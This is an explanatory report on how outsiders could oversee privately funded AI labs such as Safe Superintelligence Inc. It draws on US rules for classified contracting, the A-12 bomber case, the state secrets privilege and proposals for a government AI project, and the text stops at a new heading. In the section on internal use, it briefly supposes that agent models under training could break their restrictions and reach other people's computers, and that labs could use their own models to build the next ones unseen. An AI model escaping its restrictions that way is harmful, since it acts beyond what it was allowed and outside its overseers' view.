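# Oversight of secret research without a government sponsor: the case of the self-funded AI lab

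## The self-funded AI lab and the meaning of oversight

A self-funded AI lab is a private company that develops artificial intelligence on its investors' money, without a government contract. The United States has a long history of secret research, much of it on weapons, intelligence and nuclear energy. The government has mostly overseen that research as a sponsor, a government body that pays for research and can set conditions on it. An agency that bought a spy satellite, for example, could read the designs, send inspectors and stop the payments. Some AI companies now have billions of dollars but no sponsor, no customers and no public product, so no outsider has a buyer's rights over their work. People disagree about whether that leaves a gap in oversight or whether other law already fills it.

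### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

The best-known lab of this kind is Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI). Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist at OpenAI, announced it in June 2024, a month after he left. His co-founders were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple, Hetzner (2024) reported in *Fortune*. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. In its founding statement, SSI promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and a business model that would shield the work from short-term commercial pressure. According to GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?*, Sutskever ruled out releasing any products before then and said that by safety he meant something like nuclear safety, rather than the content moderation that internet companies do.

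SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 and $2 billion in April 2025, when it was valued at $32 billion, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, a set of forecasts about the company. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia added an investment that NVIDIA (2026) called substantial without giving a figure. The usual figure of about $5 billion comes from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters and Bloomberg, according to it-daily's *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence*. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* put the total raised at $7 billion. In October, Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, in the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, put it at $8 billion, citing *The Economist*. The three rounds add up to $8 billion if the unconfirmed Nvidia figure is right.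 SSI employs about 50 people. It has no revenue and no product, according to *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心.

In August 2026 several people close to SSI suggested that its first model was near. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides Management has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to launch a model that month. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, wrote that he had gained access to a new model and called it the most important release of the year. He did not name its maker, but 机器之心 inferred the link to SSI from scattered hints. A day later Globes expected a launch within about a week.

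As of October 2026, 28 months after SSI was founded, FutureSearch could find no model, product or paper from the company. It put the chance of any public release or announcement before 2027 at 8 per cent, down from 38 per cent in August, and the chance that SSI will have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028 at 42 per cent. These estimates come from a single forecaster, which admits that it finds SSI hard to predict. Sutskever has softened his position, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that even the direct route to superintelligence would involve gradual release. FutureSearch still expects SSI to reach the level of the leading labs around April 2031 without having shown the public anything, and outsiders to find out through leaks and expert assessment.

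### How many such labs there are

Investors use the term "neolabs" for these start-ups, which pursue long-term technical breakthroughs and are usually led by researchers who have left a large AI company or a university. According to Singh, *The Economist* counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35 per cent, or at most ten labs, had a commercial offering. Only slightly more than half had published any code.

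Investors' counts are higher. *the rise of the neolab*, from Radical Ventures, a venture firm that backs such labs, gives more than 40 labs and $40 billion over three years. Leonis Capital, another venture firm, counted 119 labs, most of them without revenue, with $94.3 billion since 2024, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese edition of the firm's report. The Leonis count and that of *The Economist* both average about $0.8 billion a lab, so their totals probably differ because they included different kinds of companies. Leonis included those working on robotics and AI for science.

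Thinking Machines Lab, the neolab of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion before it had released anything, but has since launched Tinker, a platform on which customers adapt AI models. The Leonis report compares neolabs that have not yet released a product to biotechnology companies, whose investors also pay for years of research before any sale. A drug company must complete fixed phases of clinical trials and then win a regulator's approval, and each step gives outsiders dated evidence of what the company has. A neolab moves from one private funding round to the next without such steps, and outsiders see only scattered signs of its progress. Leonis found that investors' enthusiasm in one round can itself become a reason for a higher price in the next.

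### To learn, to judge, to compel

Oversight here means an outsider's ability to learn what a project does, judge it, and make it change or stop, which are three separate powers. People also use the word more broadly, for anything from a newspaper investigation to a court order.

The power to learn is access to facts, including those the project would prefer to keep secret. For an AI lab, these would be what models it has trained, how they behaved in tests, what systems the staff let them operate, and what has gone wrong.

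The power to judge requires the expertise to interpret test results and a standard for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Access alone is of little use to an inspector who cannot tell a dangerous result from a routine one.

The power to compel is the ability to force an unwilling lab to change. It requires a consequence the lab cannot ignore, such as a fine, an injunction, or the loss of money or computing hardware.

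An outsider can easily hold one of these powers without the others. FutureSearch judges SSI in public, but it has only funding announcements, interviews and rumours to work from, and it cannot order the company to do anything. A court can order a company to stop, but a judge hears about a project only when someone with evidence and a legal claim brings a case. The test for each mechanism below is who would learn what, who would judge it and by what standard, and who could then force the lab to act.

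### State secrets and trade secrets

Classified work is work whose details the government restricts because their disclosure could damage national security. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, officials sort such information into three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, by how severe the damage would be. A security clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that a person is fit to see information up to a given level. To see particular information, the holder must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and need the information for their job. Companies that hold classified material need a facility clearance.

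Under the order, an official may classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had it produced, or controls it. Research that a private lab conceives, pays for and keeps on its own computers normally meets none of those conditions, however sensitive it is. The most important exception is nuclear information.

Such a company has trade secrets. Federal law protects information as a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. No official approves or registers the secret. The owner can sue a person who steals it, and prosecutors can treat the theft as a crime, but a rival who makes the same discovery independently breaks no law. Unlike a contractor holding classified designs, the owner is also free to publish the information at any time.

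When the state keeps a project secret from the public, some officials still have a duty to know about it, including the agency that runs it, the agency's inspector general, and the congressional committees that approve its funding, though they may supervise it poorly. A company with a trade secret chooses who knows about it, and may tell nobody beyond its staff and a few investors.

Trade secrecy is also the weaker barrier because it gives a company rights against thieves and disloyal employees, but no general right to refuse a government body that has lawful authority to demand information. Courts and agencies regularly obtain trade secrets and keep them confidential. For a self-funded lab, the main legal difficulty is finding a body that has such authority over AI research and knows enough about the lab to use it.

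### The example lab

The test case is a hypothetical private US company, referred to here as the example lab. SSI would make a poor test case because too little about it is public, and an analysis of its legal duties could read as an accusation. The example lab has $5 billion of investors' money, 80 staff, no revenue and no government contract. It has trained one model, using 3×10^26 arithmetic operations, and only its own staff use that model.

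These numbers are consistent. Suppose a chip sustains 4×10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. The training run then takes 7.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 208 million chip-hours, and costs roughly $420 million. About 87,000 such chips would finish it in 100 days. Failed experiments and smaller trial runs would add to the cost, but a lab with $5 billion could pay for all of it without selling anything.

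These features also affect which legal duties apply to the lab. A trigger is a fact that brings a legal duty into force. Common triggers include revenue, a product release and public funding. The example lab has none of these, but it does have a very large training run, which a legislature could make a trigger.

The example lab does not describe SSI, which has published nothing about the size of its training runs or how its staff use its models. The example also does not imply wrongdoing, because a company may lawfully raise private money, keep its research secret and put off selling anything for years.

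### Why a model kept inside the company can matter outside it

Internal use is a developer's use of its own AI model without releasing it to outsiders. This has safety advantages, because strangers cannot ask the model to help them with a crime and competitors cannot train their own systems on its answers. The example lab would pose very little risk if the risk from AI came only from customers.

But a model can act on the outside world before its release, because developers now train and test models as agents, which run programs and use computer networks to carry out tasks. If an agent has a network connection and its restrictions fail, it can reach other people's computers during training. At the example lab, the 80 staff might be the only people who knew this had happened, and the lab has no customers who would ask.

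A second concern is that a lab can use its model to build the next one. Discovery Loop, which Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean and three colleagues founded in August 2026, has raised $1.2 billion and set its agents to work on machine-learning research. Dean claims the agents have already completed more than 5,000 automated cycles of improvement to the company's models and infrastructure, according to Inc. Russia, a business news site. The company has 43 staff and has disclosed no commercial product, though it has begun to show early results to possible customers. Inc. Russia adds that there is no evidence so far that its system can develop more powerful generations of AI entirely by itself. Even partial success would weaken the common assumption that outsiders can follow a lab's progress by watching its releases.

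Anthropic, a much larger developer, has given a similar warning about itself. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *AI #193* that Anthropic stated in its revised S-1 that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. An S-1 is the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. Companies include warnings in these filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the statement is weak evidence that the acceleration is close. It is better evidence that Anthropic's lawyers think investors should know about the effects of internal use. The example lab raises all its money privately, so it doesn't file an S-1.

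Other developers also don't know what a lab is doing in secret. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at a competitive disadvantage, and that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. OpenAI has a commercial interest in rules that would also bind its rivals, which is a reason for caution about its statement. But the complaint is plausible, since companies have no right to inspect each other's unreleased models. Some employees want the government involved. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in his newsletter a statement in which about 1,337 employees ask the United States to help them pace AI progress. The signatories include senior staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SSI.

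## The view that the paying customer made oversight work

On one account, oversight of secret research in the United States depended mainly on contract leverage, meaning a customer's power to inspect or change the work, withhold payment or end the contract. If that is right, most of the controls on a defence contractor do not apply to the example lab.

No standard book or paper seems to set out this view. The closest statement of it is a remark in a 2011 Supreme Court opinion that defence contractors have good reason to behave because they want the next contract. Readers have to assemble the fuller argument from the contracting rules, the laws on secret military programs, and the record of the A-12, a Navy aircraft that the Pentagon cancelled in 1991.

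### A classified contract from start to finish

Suppose the Air Force wants a company that has never held a government secret to write software that analyses classified satellite images. The company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. The federal rule in eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires a government contracting office or an already cleared contractor to request it on the company's behalf. The access must also meet a legitimate need of the US government or a foreign government.

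A security agency, which for most military contracts is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, then examines the company. The company must have a record of lawful conduct, and it must not be under so much foreign ownership or influence that a clearance would conflict with the national interest. Its senior manager, security officer and the official who handles insider threats need personal clearances. Officials therefore know who owns and runs the company before it receives any secrets.

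The contract comes with a security specification, form DD 254, which sets out the level of classified information the staff will see, where they may keep it, and which guides they must use to decide what is secret. The form also binds the company to the industrial security rule, Part 117 of title 32 of the federal regulations. The rule covers classified information that contractors develop as well as information the government discloses to them (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). eCFR's *Procedures* requires a contractor to protect all the classified information it possesses, both at its own sites and at government sites.

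The company has to inspect itself, admit the security agency's inspectors, and report events such as a change of owner, a lost document or a suspicious approach to an employee. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, supervises the system across the government. The inspectors check whether the company protects secrets, not whether the research is dangerous, so a company with a hazardous AI model on a well-guarded server could pass.

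The Air Force program office, which manages the project, judges the work itself. Its engineers read designs, attend tests and compare the results with the contract's specification. If the government reimburses the company's costs or shares its overruns, the Defense Contract Audit Agency can also examine the records behind the bills. The usual records clause gives similar access to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, and lets it interview employees about the contract. These rights generally last until three years after the final payment. A company that sells a finished commercial product at a fixed price has to show the government much less, because the price does not depend on its costs.

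The program office can order changes to the work within the scope of the contract. Under the standard stop-work clause, the contracting officer can halt all or part of the work for 90 days. The government must then cancel the stop-work order or end the work, unless both sides agree to extend the halt.

The government can terminate a contract for convenience, because it no longer wants the work, or for default, because the contractor has failed to perform. As the Supreme Court explained in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), a company ordinarily recovers its costs and a reasonable profit on the work done after a termination for convenience, but after a default it may have to return payments for work the government never accepted.

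The security agency may withdraw a company's clearance when the contract ends and the company no longer needs access. The company must then return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. The rule makes an exception for a Department of Homeland Security program that clears companies to receive classified information about threats to critical infrastructure, but that program gives no agency a customer's rights over the companies' research.

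At every stage, the Air Force's rights extend only to the contracted work. If the company trains an unrelated AI model with its own money, the program office has no contractual right to see it. A contract can also shield the company from some lawsuits over work the government directed.

### Inspectors general and reports to Congress

A program office usually wants its project to succeed, so other officials watch the office. The Department of Defense's inspector general investigates the department's programs, can subpoena documents from contractors, and reports to both Congress and the Secretary of Defense. The inspector general can recommend that the department end a contract but cannot end it. GAO plays a similar role for Congress.

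A special access program is a classified program that limits who may know of it more tightly than its classification level requires. Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires an annual report to Congress on these programs. The report gives the total budget request and, for each program, a short description, its main milestones, its cost in each past year and its expected cost over the next several years. For a new program, the Secretary of Defense must also justify the special status and identify existing programs with a similar technology or mission. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees at least 30 days before starting a special access program.

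The Secretary may leave information out of these reports if including it would harm national security, and give it only to the chairman and senior minority member of each defence committee. The section lists three such committees in each chamber, so at most 12 members of Congress would receive the details of a program waived in this way. Congress has written parallel rules for programs that use different secrecy restrictions, called alternative compensatory control measures, so an official cannot avoid reporting a program simply by choosing that label.

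It is unclear whether the annual reports are still compulsory. According to an editorial note to section 119, the duty to file them ended on 31 December 2021. But another section of the U.S. Code, on secret programs at other agencies, still describes the Pentagon as required to report. The editorial note does not mention the 30-day notice.

All these duties fall on the Secretary of Defense and concern the department's own programs, which need money from Congress each year. Members who dislike a program can refuse to fund it. The example lab is not in any budget request, so its research would never appear in these reports, however secret or dangerous it was.

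### Whistleblowers and false claims

A contractor's employees often know more than any inspector. Section 4701 of title 10 protects employees of defence contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients who report wrongdoing, and section 4712 of title 41 does the same for most civilian agencies. Employees may report gross mismanagement of a contract, gross waste of federal money, a breach of law related to the contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, GAO or certain managers inside the company, among others. If the company retaliates, an inspector general investigates, and the head of the agency can order the company to reinstate the employee with back pay. Separate rules apply to some intelligence work.

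The clause on public danger has nothing to do with money, so an engineer could use it to report a hazardous AI system, but only if the engineer works for a company with a federal contract or grant. Someone at the example lab who reported the same hazard would have no protection under either law.

The False Claims Act of 1863 gives employees a financial reason to report fraud against the government. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A private person can sue in the government's name and keep 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. Suppose the Air Force's contractor billed for a safety test it never ran. An engineer who knew this could sue, although the government might block the case if a trial would reveal state secrets. If the example lab lied to its investors about the same test,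 it might be committing fraud, but the Act would not apply because the lab had not claimed money from the government.

### Research the government reimburses

Defence contractors also do research that no agency has ordered. They choose the subject, pay for the work first, and then charge part of the cost to their government contracts as overhead, like rent and accounting. The procurement rules call such research independent research and development. If a company spends $100 million on it, and contracts that reimburse its costs make up 60 per cent of its business, the government pays roughly $60 million.

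The controls are correspondingly limited. Auditors check that the costs are real, reasonable and charged to the right contracts. To be reimbursed, larger contractors have also had to describe their projects in a Pentagon technical database. But no specification defines success, and no contracting officer can order the research to stop. The government can refuse to reimburse the cost, but the company can then continue at its own expense. The industrial security rule applies to any classified information the research uses, whoever pays.

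These projects are the closest thing in defence contracting to the work of a self-funded lab, but the government's information about them still depends on its paying a share of their cost. The example lab has no contracts to charge overhead to, so it has no reason to report to the database.

### Which controls depend on payment

The table shows what triggers each control and whether it would apply to a company that takes no government money. The table omits nuclear information because the government can control it no matter who produces it.

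| Mechanism | What it attaches to | Without payment |
|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance and security inspections | Access to government secrets | Normally unavailable, because the company has no government need to meet |
| Form DD 254 | Access to government secrets under a contract | No |
| Cost audits and access to records | Payment | No, apart from records of recent contracts |
| Change and stop-work orders | Payment | No |
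| Termination of the contract | Payment | No |
| Inspector general reviews | An agency's programs and spending | Little reach into the company |
| GAO reviews of company records | Payment | Little reach into the company |
| Special access program reports | Government programs and their budgets | No |
| Contractor whistleblower laws | Payment to the employer | No |
| False Claims Act | Claims on government money, and debts to the government | Past claims and hidden debts only |
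| Reports on reimbursed research | Payment through overhead | No |
| Congressional subpoenas | General law | Yes |

On paper, this strongly supports the view. Most of the controls don't apply unless the government is paying, including every one that lets an official order the work to stop. The table does not show how well the controls work when the government pays.

### The A-12

The A-12 was to be a stealth bomber that could fly from aircraft carriers. In January 1988 the Navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a contract to develop it, with a target price of $4.379 billion and a ceiling of $4.777 billion. The Navy and the companies would share any costs between the target and the ceiling, and the companies would pay everything above the ceiling. The companies promised a first flight in June 1990. The A-12 had been a special access program from the beginning, according to the Department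 of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991).

The Pentagon had an office of cost analysts whose job was to find overruns on large contracts. Abba, who was the department's senior analyst for contract performance at the time, recalls in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (2026) that the office could not see the A-12's figures because they were classified. On 26 March 1990 Gary Christle, who headed Abba's office, finally gained access with a colleague. Within about two days Christle concluded that the project would exceed its ceiling by at least $1 billion.

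Christle worked from the cost reports that the companies sent to the Navy every month. The Navy forwarded them each quarter to the Secretary of Defense's staff, who kept them under special access restrictions. Christle compared the reports with the record of earlier aircraft. Abba admired Christle and later testified for the government in the A-12 litigation, so he is hardly a neutral source, but the Department of Defense Inspector General gives the same dates and estimate.

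Secrecy got in the way of other checks. Aviation Week (1990) reported that the Navy left the A-12 out of a standard oversight report because the computer that prepared the report was in a private building without a clearance. When a team of Pentagon cost specialists visited General Dynamics in January 1990, security rules required them to give their notes to the company for review. One set then went missing, and the company later decided that the notes had contained nothing classified.

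Yet secrecy is only part of the explanation, because several people with access knew that the project was in trouble. A Navy cost analyst warned the program manager in 1989 of a possible overrun of up to $200 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991). In October 1989 the Pentagon comptroller's staff wrote a paper projecting an overrun of $500 million and a delay of a year. They withdrew it after the Navy Secretary and John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, disagreed with it.

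Betti also gave little weight to Christle's estimate, because he regarded Christle as a "new kid on the block" on this aircraft. He relied on assurances from the Navy and the contractors. Staff mentioned the $1 billion figure to Defense Secretary Dick Cheney at a briefing on 5 April, without special emphasis. GAO's *Navy's A-12 Avenger* records that three weeks later Cheney told Congress that the companies would complete development within the ceiling price. On 31 May the Navy ordered six more aircraft for $1.198 billion. The next day the companies told the Navy that they would exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb, miss the first-flight date and fall short of some specifications.

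A Navy inquiry found that the existing controls could have revealed the problem if officials had operated them properly. According to Abba's summary of its findings, an admiral held back bad cost news so that it would not distract a senior official from approving the next stage. The method of payment made matters worse by giving the companies a reason to stay optimistic. They received progress payments, instalments for work still under way, which a forecast of an overrun would have reduced. Auditors later calculated that the government had overpaid by about $227 million on the development contract because the companies had not used an acceptable estimate of the final cost.

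One of the clearest public warnings about the A-12 came from the companies' financial reports, not from the contract. General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas had shareholders and had to report their finances to the Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter. For the second quarter of 1990, General Dynamics reported a $450 million loss on the A-12, while McDonnell Douglas reported none. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee asked the inspector general to explain how equal partners could report such different results. The example lab has no such duty to publish its finances.

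Once the problem became known, the customer acted quickly. The Navy removed its program manager and two admirals from their posts, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990), and Betti resigned. On 17 December the Navy gave the companies until 2 January to correct their failures. The inspector general's team recommended termination on 4 January 1991, and the Navy terminated the contract for default on 7 January. By then the Navy expected development to cost $7.5 billion and the companies expected $5.4 billion, according to GAO's *A-12 Contract and Material*.

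Getting the money back was much harder. The companies had spent $3.88 billion. The government had paid them $2.68 billion and demanded the return of about $1.35 billion. In February 1991 the Pentagon agreed to postpone collection until the courts had ruled, because it feared for the companies' finances and wanted to preserve the defence industry. It needed the companies for other weapons, which limited how hard it could press them.

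The companies sued, arguing that the government should have shared what it knew about building stealth aircraft from two earlier projects, the B-2 and the F-117A. If true, this might have excused their failure. The courts found they could not examine the argument safely. Two witnesses had already disclosed military secrets during questioning, and copies of one transcript circulated for a month before security officials noticed. A trial judge awarded the companies $1.2 billion in 1996, but an appeals court overturned the award, and later rulings favoured the government. At one point about 60 lawyers for the two sides worked full-time on the dispute, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suit filed in ’91 over aircraft settled* (2014).

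In 2011 the Supreme Court set aside a ruling that could have cost the companies $3 billion with interest, according to AJOT's *Boeing, General Dynamics reach 400 mln A-12 settlement with Navy*. The justices held unanimously that when state secrets prevent a court from hearing a plausible defence, neither side can obtain relief and each keeps the money it holds. The companies kept the $1.35 billion but could not recover their other losses. The Court thought future contractors could protect themselves by negotiating the timing and size of progress payments. The government can protect itself the same way, since its safest leverage in a secret project is the money it has not yet paid.

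In this opinion, the Court addressed the worry that companies would invent defences to force the government to invoke state secrets. It described contractors as "repeat players" who would behave rather than risk losing the next large contract. This is a plausible aside, but the Court cited no evidence that the prospect of future work keeps contractors honest. The two A-12 companies had good reason to want more Navy contracts, and they still reported their problems late.

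The dispute ended in January 2014. The companies agreed to provide aircraft and services worth $400 million, about $200 million each, and to drop their own claims for more than $1 billion. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government and Contractors Seek to End Long-Running “A-12” Litigation*, the government had sought $1.33 billion. It recovered about 30 per cent of that, not counting interest, after 23 years.

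The A-12 supports the claim that a paying customer can stop a secret project. Three weeks after its formal warning, the Pentagon ended work on which the companies had been spending at least $120 million a month. But no other customer was likely to buy a carrier bomber that the Navy had rejected. An AI lab that loses a government contract can continue with its investors' money and sell its model elsewhere. A $100 million contract would equal 2 per cent of the money the example lab has raised, so the lab could give it up rather than obey an unwelcome order.

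The case is weaker evidence that a customer will learn about problems in time or judge them well. The Navy wanted the aircraft, and some of its officers protected the project from the people who were supposed to examine it. They played down problems with cost, delay and performance, even though these hurt the Navy itself. A customer has even less reason to look for dangers to other people.

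## The dispute over giving the lab a government sponsor

If most controls on secret research depend on government money, an obvious remedy is to give the self-funded lab a government sponsor. Several proposals would do this, although most aim chiefly to outpace China or keep out its spies. Opponents argue that sponsors have often protected secret work from accountability, especially in court.

### Proposals for a government program

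The best-known proposal is "IV. The Project", part of *Situational Awareness*, an essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of mental work. The labs might merge more or less voluntarily, in a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, without the government having to buy them. They would work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

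Aschenbrenner thought that no private company could keep its models from Chinese intelligence without help from American agencies. He also argued that a chief executive should not control what might become the most powerful weapon in the world, since elected governments already command armies under long-tested laws. He doubted that ordinary regulation could keep up in a year when the situation changed every week and someone had to decide whether to delay a training run by three months. He conceded that a government project might be incompetent, and described his main claim as a forecast rather than a recommendation.

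In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal the first of its 32 recommendations. It wanted Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to MeriTalk. The commission also asked for multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a Pentagon rating that would put the program's orders ahead of others. Tong reported for Reuters, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that the commission stressed partnership between government and business but gave no specific investment strategy. Neither the Trump administration nor Congress intended to regulate AI much when Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners.

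*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues on security grounds for deeper government involvement. It claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. If that is right, the example lab would be an attractive target too.

The proposals of 2026 range more widely. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country cannot leave to oligarchs. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) would keep the labs privately owned. Each lab would promise to devote at least 75 per cent of its computing power to outside users. The president would direct the Genesis Mission towards curing cancer, using a federal science program to which developers have committed $2.4 billion in computing. Outside evaluators would check that the labs kept their promise, and the leading labs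 agreed to admit such evaluators under a White House accord in September 2026. The example lab uses all its computing power for its own research, so it would have to change its whole business to comply. But the accord is voluntary, and only six companies signed it, not including the example lab.

Others reject the whole idea. Adam Thierer argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) that every major technological revolution brings the same call for central management or public ownership.

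### What a contract would restore

A contract covering the example lab's main research would restore much of officials' power to learn about that research. They could read test results, attend experiments and question staff. But the lab could keep its most capable model outside the contract. The merger that Aschenbrenner describes would mostly prevent this, because the project would absorb the labs' central work.

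A government sponsor would restore the power to judge the lab's research only if the agency both hired people who understood the results and wrote a standard for acceptable risk. Neither Aschenbrenner nor the commission proposed such a standard. The managers of a program created to win a race also have a reason to accept risks that an independent examiner would refuse.

The government would regain the power to compel the lab only if it paid for most of the work, because the lab could give up a small contract. If Congress paid for the computers, officials could shut the project down.

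Sponsorship also changes who counts as an outsider. A government that pays for a project and directs it has its own reputation at stake, so somebody else has to watch the government. Aschenbrenner saw this problem and notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials of an AI project. Courts could also provide outside oversight, but a government sponsor can make it much harder for them to hear a case.

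### The state secrets privilege

Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, suspects that some AI companies want a government sponsor to shift their legal liabilities. He told CNBC that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to talk about government intervention for this purpose, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026). Karp was guessing at their motives and offered no evidence, and Palantir itself sells software to the Pentagon. But government work does bring legal protections.

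The state secrets privilege lets the US government withhold evidence from a court when disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in United States v. Reynolds (1953). An Air Force B-29 bomber had crashed in Georgia in October 1948 while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine people died, including three civilian observers, whose widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to show the report even to the judge in private, so he ruled for the widows and awarded them $225,000.

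The Supreme Court reversed the decision. Under its rule, the head of the department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides, without reading the evidence if possible, whether there is a reasonable danger that it would expose military secrets. If there is, the privilege holds, however badly the plaintiff needs the evidence.

The widows settled for $170,000. In 2000 a daughter of one of the dead men found the declassified report, which described poor maintenance and gave no details of the secret equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, but a federal appeals court refused in 2005, partly because the report contained technical information about the bomber that the Air Force might reasonably have wanted to protect.

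The state secrets privilege can exclude a single document from a case or end the case. In the A-12 litigation, it left both the Navy and its contractors without a remedy.

### Burned waste at Area 51

Workers at Area 51, a secret Air Force base near Groom Lake in Nevada, said that crews there had burned toxic waste in open trenches during the 1970s and 1980s. They blamed the smoke for skin, liver and lung disease. Biochemists at Rutgers University examined tissue samples and found high levels of dioxin and other toxic chemicals.

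Several workers went to court anonymously in 1994, and the widows of two others, Robert Frost and Walter Kasza, eventually joined them. One suit accused the Pentagon of breaking the federal hazardous waste law. The other accused the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), then under Carol Browner, of failing to inspect the base. The plaintiffs mainly wanted the government to obey the law and tell them what they had breathed in, which would have helped their doctors.

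The EPA inspected the base after the workers sued. A trial judge held that the agency had to publish its findings unless the president granted an exemption. In September 1995 President Clinton exempted the base from any duty under the waste laws to disclose classified information about it. The Secretary of the Air Force claimed the state secrets privilege over the evidence the workers needed for their case against the Pentagon.

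The trial judge ruled for the government, and in Kasza v. Browner (1998) the federal appeals court for the western states agreed. The appeals court held that the subject of the case was a state secret, so no trial could safely take place. It also accepted that the government could withhold harmless-looking facts if an enemy could combine them into something revealing. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. No court decided whether the Air Force had burned the waste illegally or whether the smoke had made anyone ill.

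A sponsor can therefore win without proving that its secret work was safe. Inspectors from another agency learned something about the base, but the people who might have been harmed could not use the inspectors' findings.

### The contractor defence and indemnities

A private company that works for the government can gain legal protections. In 1983 David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash off Virginia but drowned inside the aircraft. His father sued the manufacturer, a division of United Technologies, arguing that the escape hatch opened outwards, so water pressure had held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award.

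In Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have matched them, and the contractor must have warned the government of any dangers known to it but not to the government. The last condition gives contractors a reason to disclose dangers to the government. But a separate rule prevents service members and their families from suing the government over most injuries in service, so when a contractor succeeds with this defence, they may have nobody left to sue.

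An AI lab might struggle to use this defence. An official can approve a design that specifies which way a hatch opens, but could not easily approve a model's behaviour in advance, because the model learns much of it in training.

Indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses, could matter more. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the Pentagon and certain other agencies indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires the Department of Energy to indemnify its contractors for nuclear accidents. Victims can benefit, since the Treasury can pay far more than most companies, but the contractor loses part of its financial reason to be careful.

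### The raid on Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made plutonium cores for nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy owned it, and Rockwell International had run it under contract since 1975. The department claimed that its weapons plants were exempt from the hazardous waste law, until a federal judge in Tennessee rejected the argument in 1984. A 1986 department memo described some of the waste facilities at Rocky Flats as patently illegal, but the department kept paying Rockwell performance bonuses.

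The FBI and the EPA began investigating with help from a former engineer at the plant. In December 1988 an FBI aircraft flew over the plant at night with an infrared camera, looking for heat from an incinerator that was supposed to be closed. On 6 June 1989 more than 70 agents entered with a search warrant. The FBI got the first of them inside without warning by arranging a meeting with the plant's managers about a supposed threat from environmental extremists.

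A special grand jury heard evidence for more than two years. In March 1992 Rockwell agreed to plead guilty to ten environmental crimes, five of them felonies, including illegally storing hazardous waste and polluting water. It paid $18.5 million, then the largest fine for hazardous waste offences, but less than the bonuses it had received for running the plant. Prosecutors did not charge it with secret incineration.

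They also charged no individuals, although grand jurors had wanted to indict people at both Rockwell and the department. The grand jurors wrote their own report, and the judge released only an edited version. Rockwell had argued that the department knew about its practices and had exempted it from most environmental law.

Neighbours sued Rockwell and the plant's previous operator, Dow Chemical, in 1990. The companies settled for $375 million in 2016, but the department had indemnified them, so taxpayers paid the settlement.

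Rocky Flats is evidence against the idea that a sponsor will police its contractor, because the department had known about the violations for years. It also shows that criminal law can sometimes be enforced despite secrecy. The investigators came from other agencies, and they could rely on a statute that set rules for how a company must store waste and which permits it needed.

### Suing the example lab

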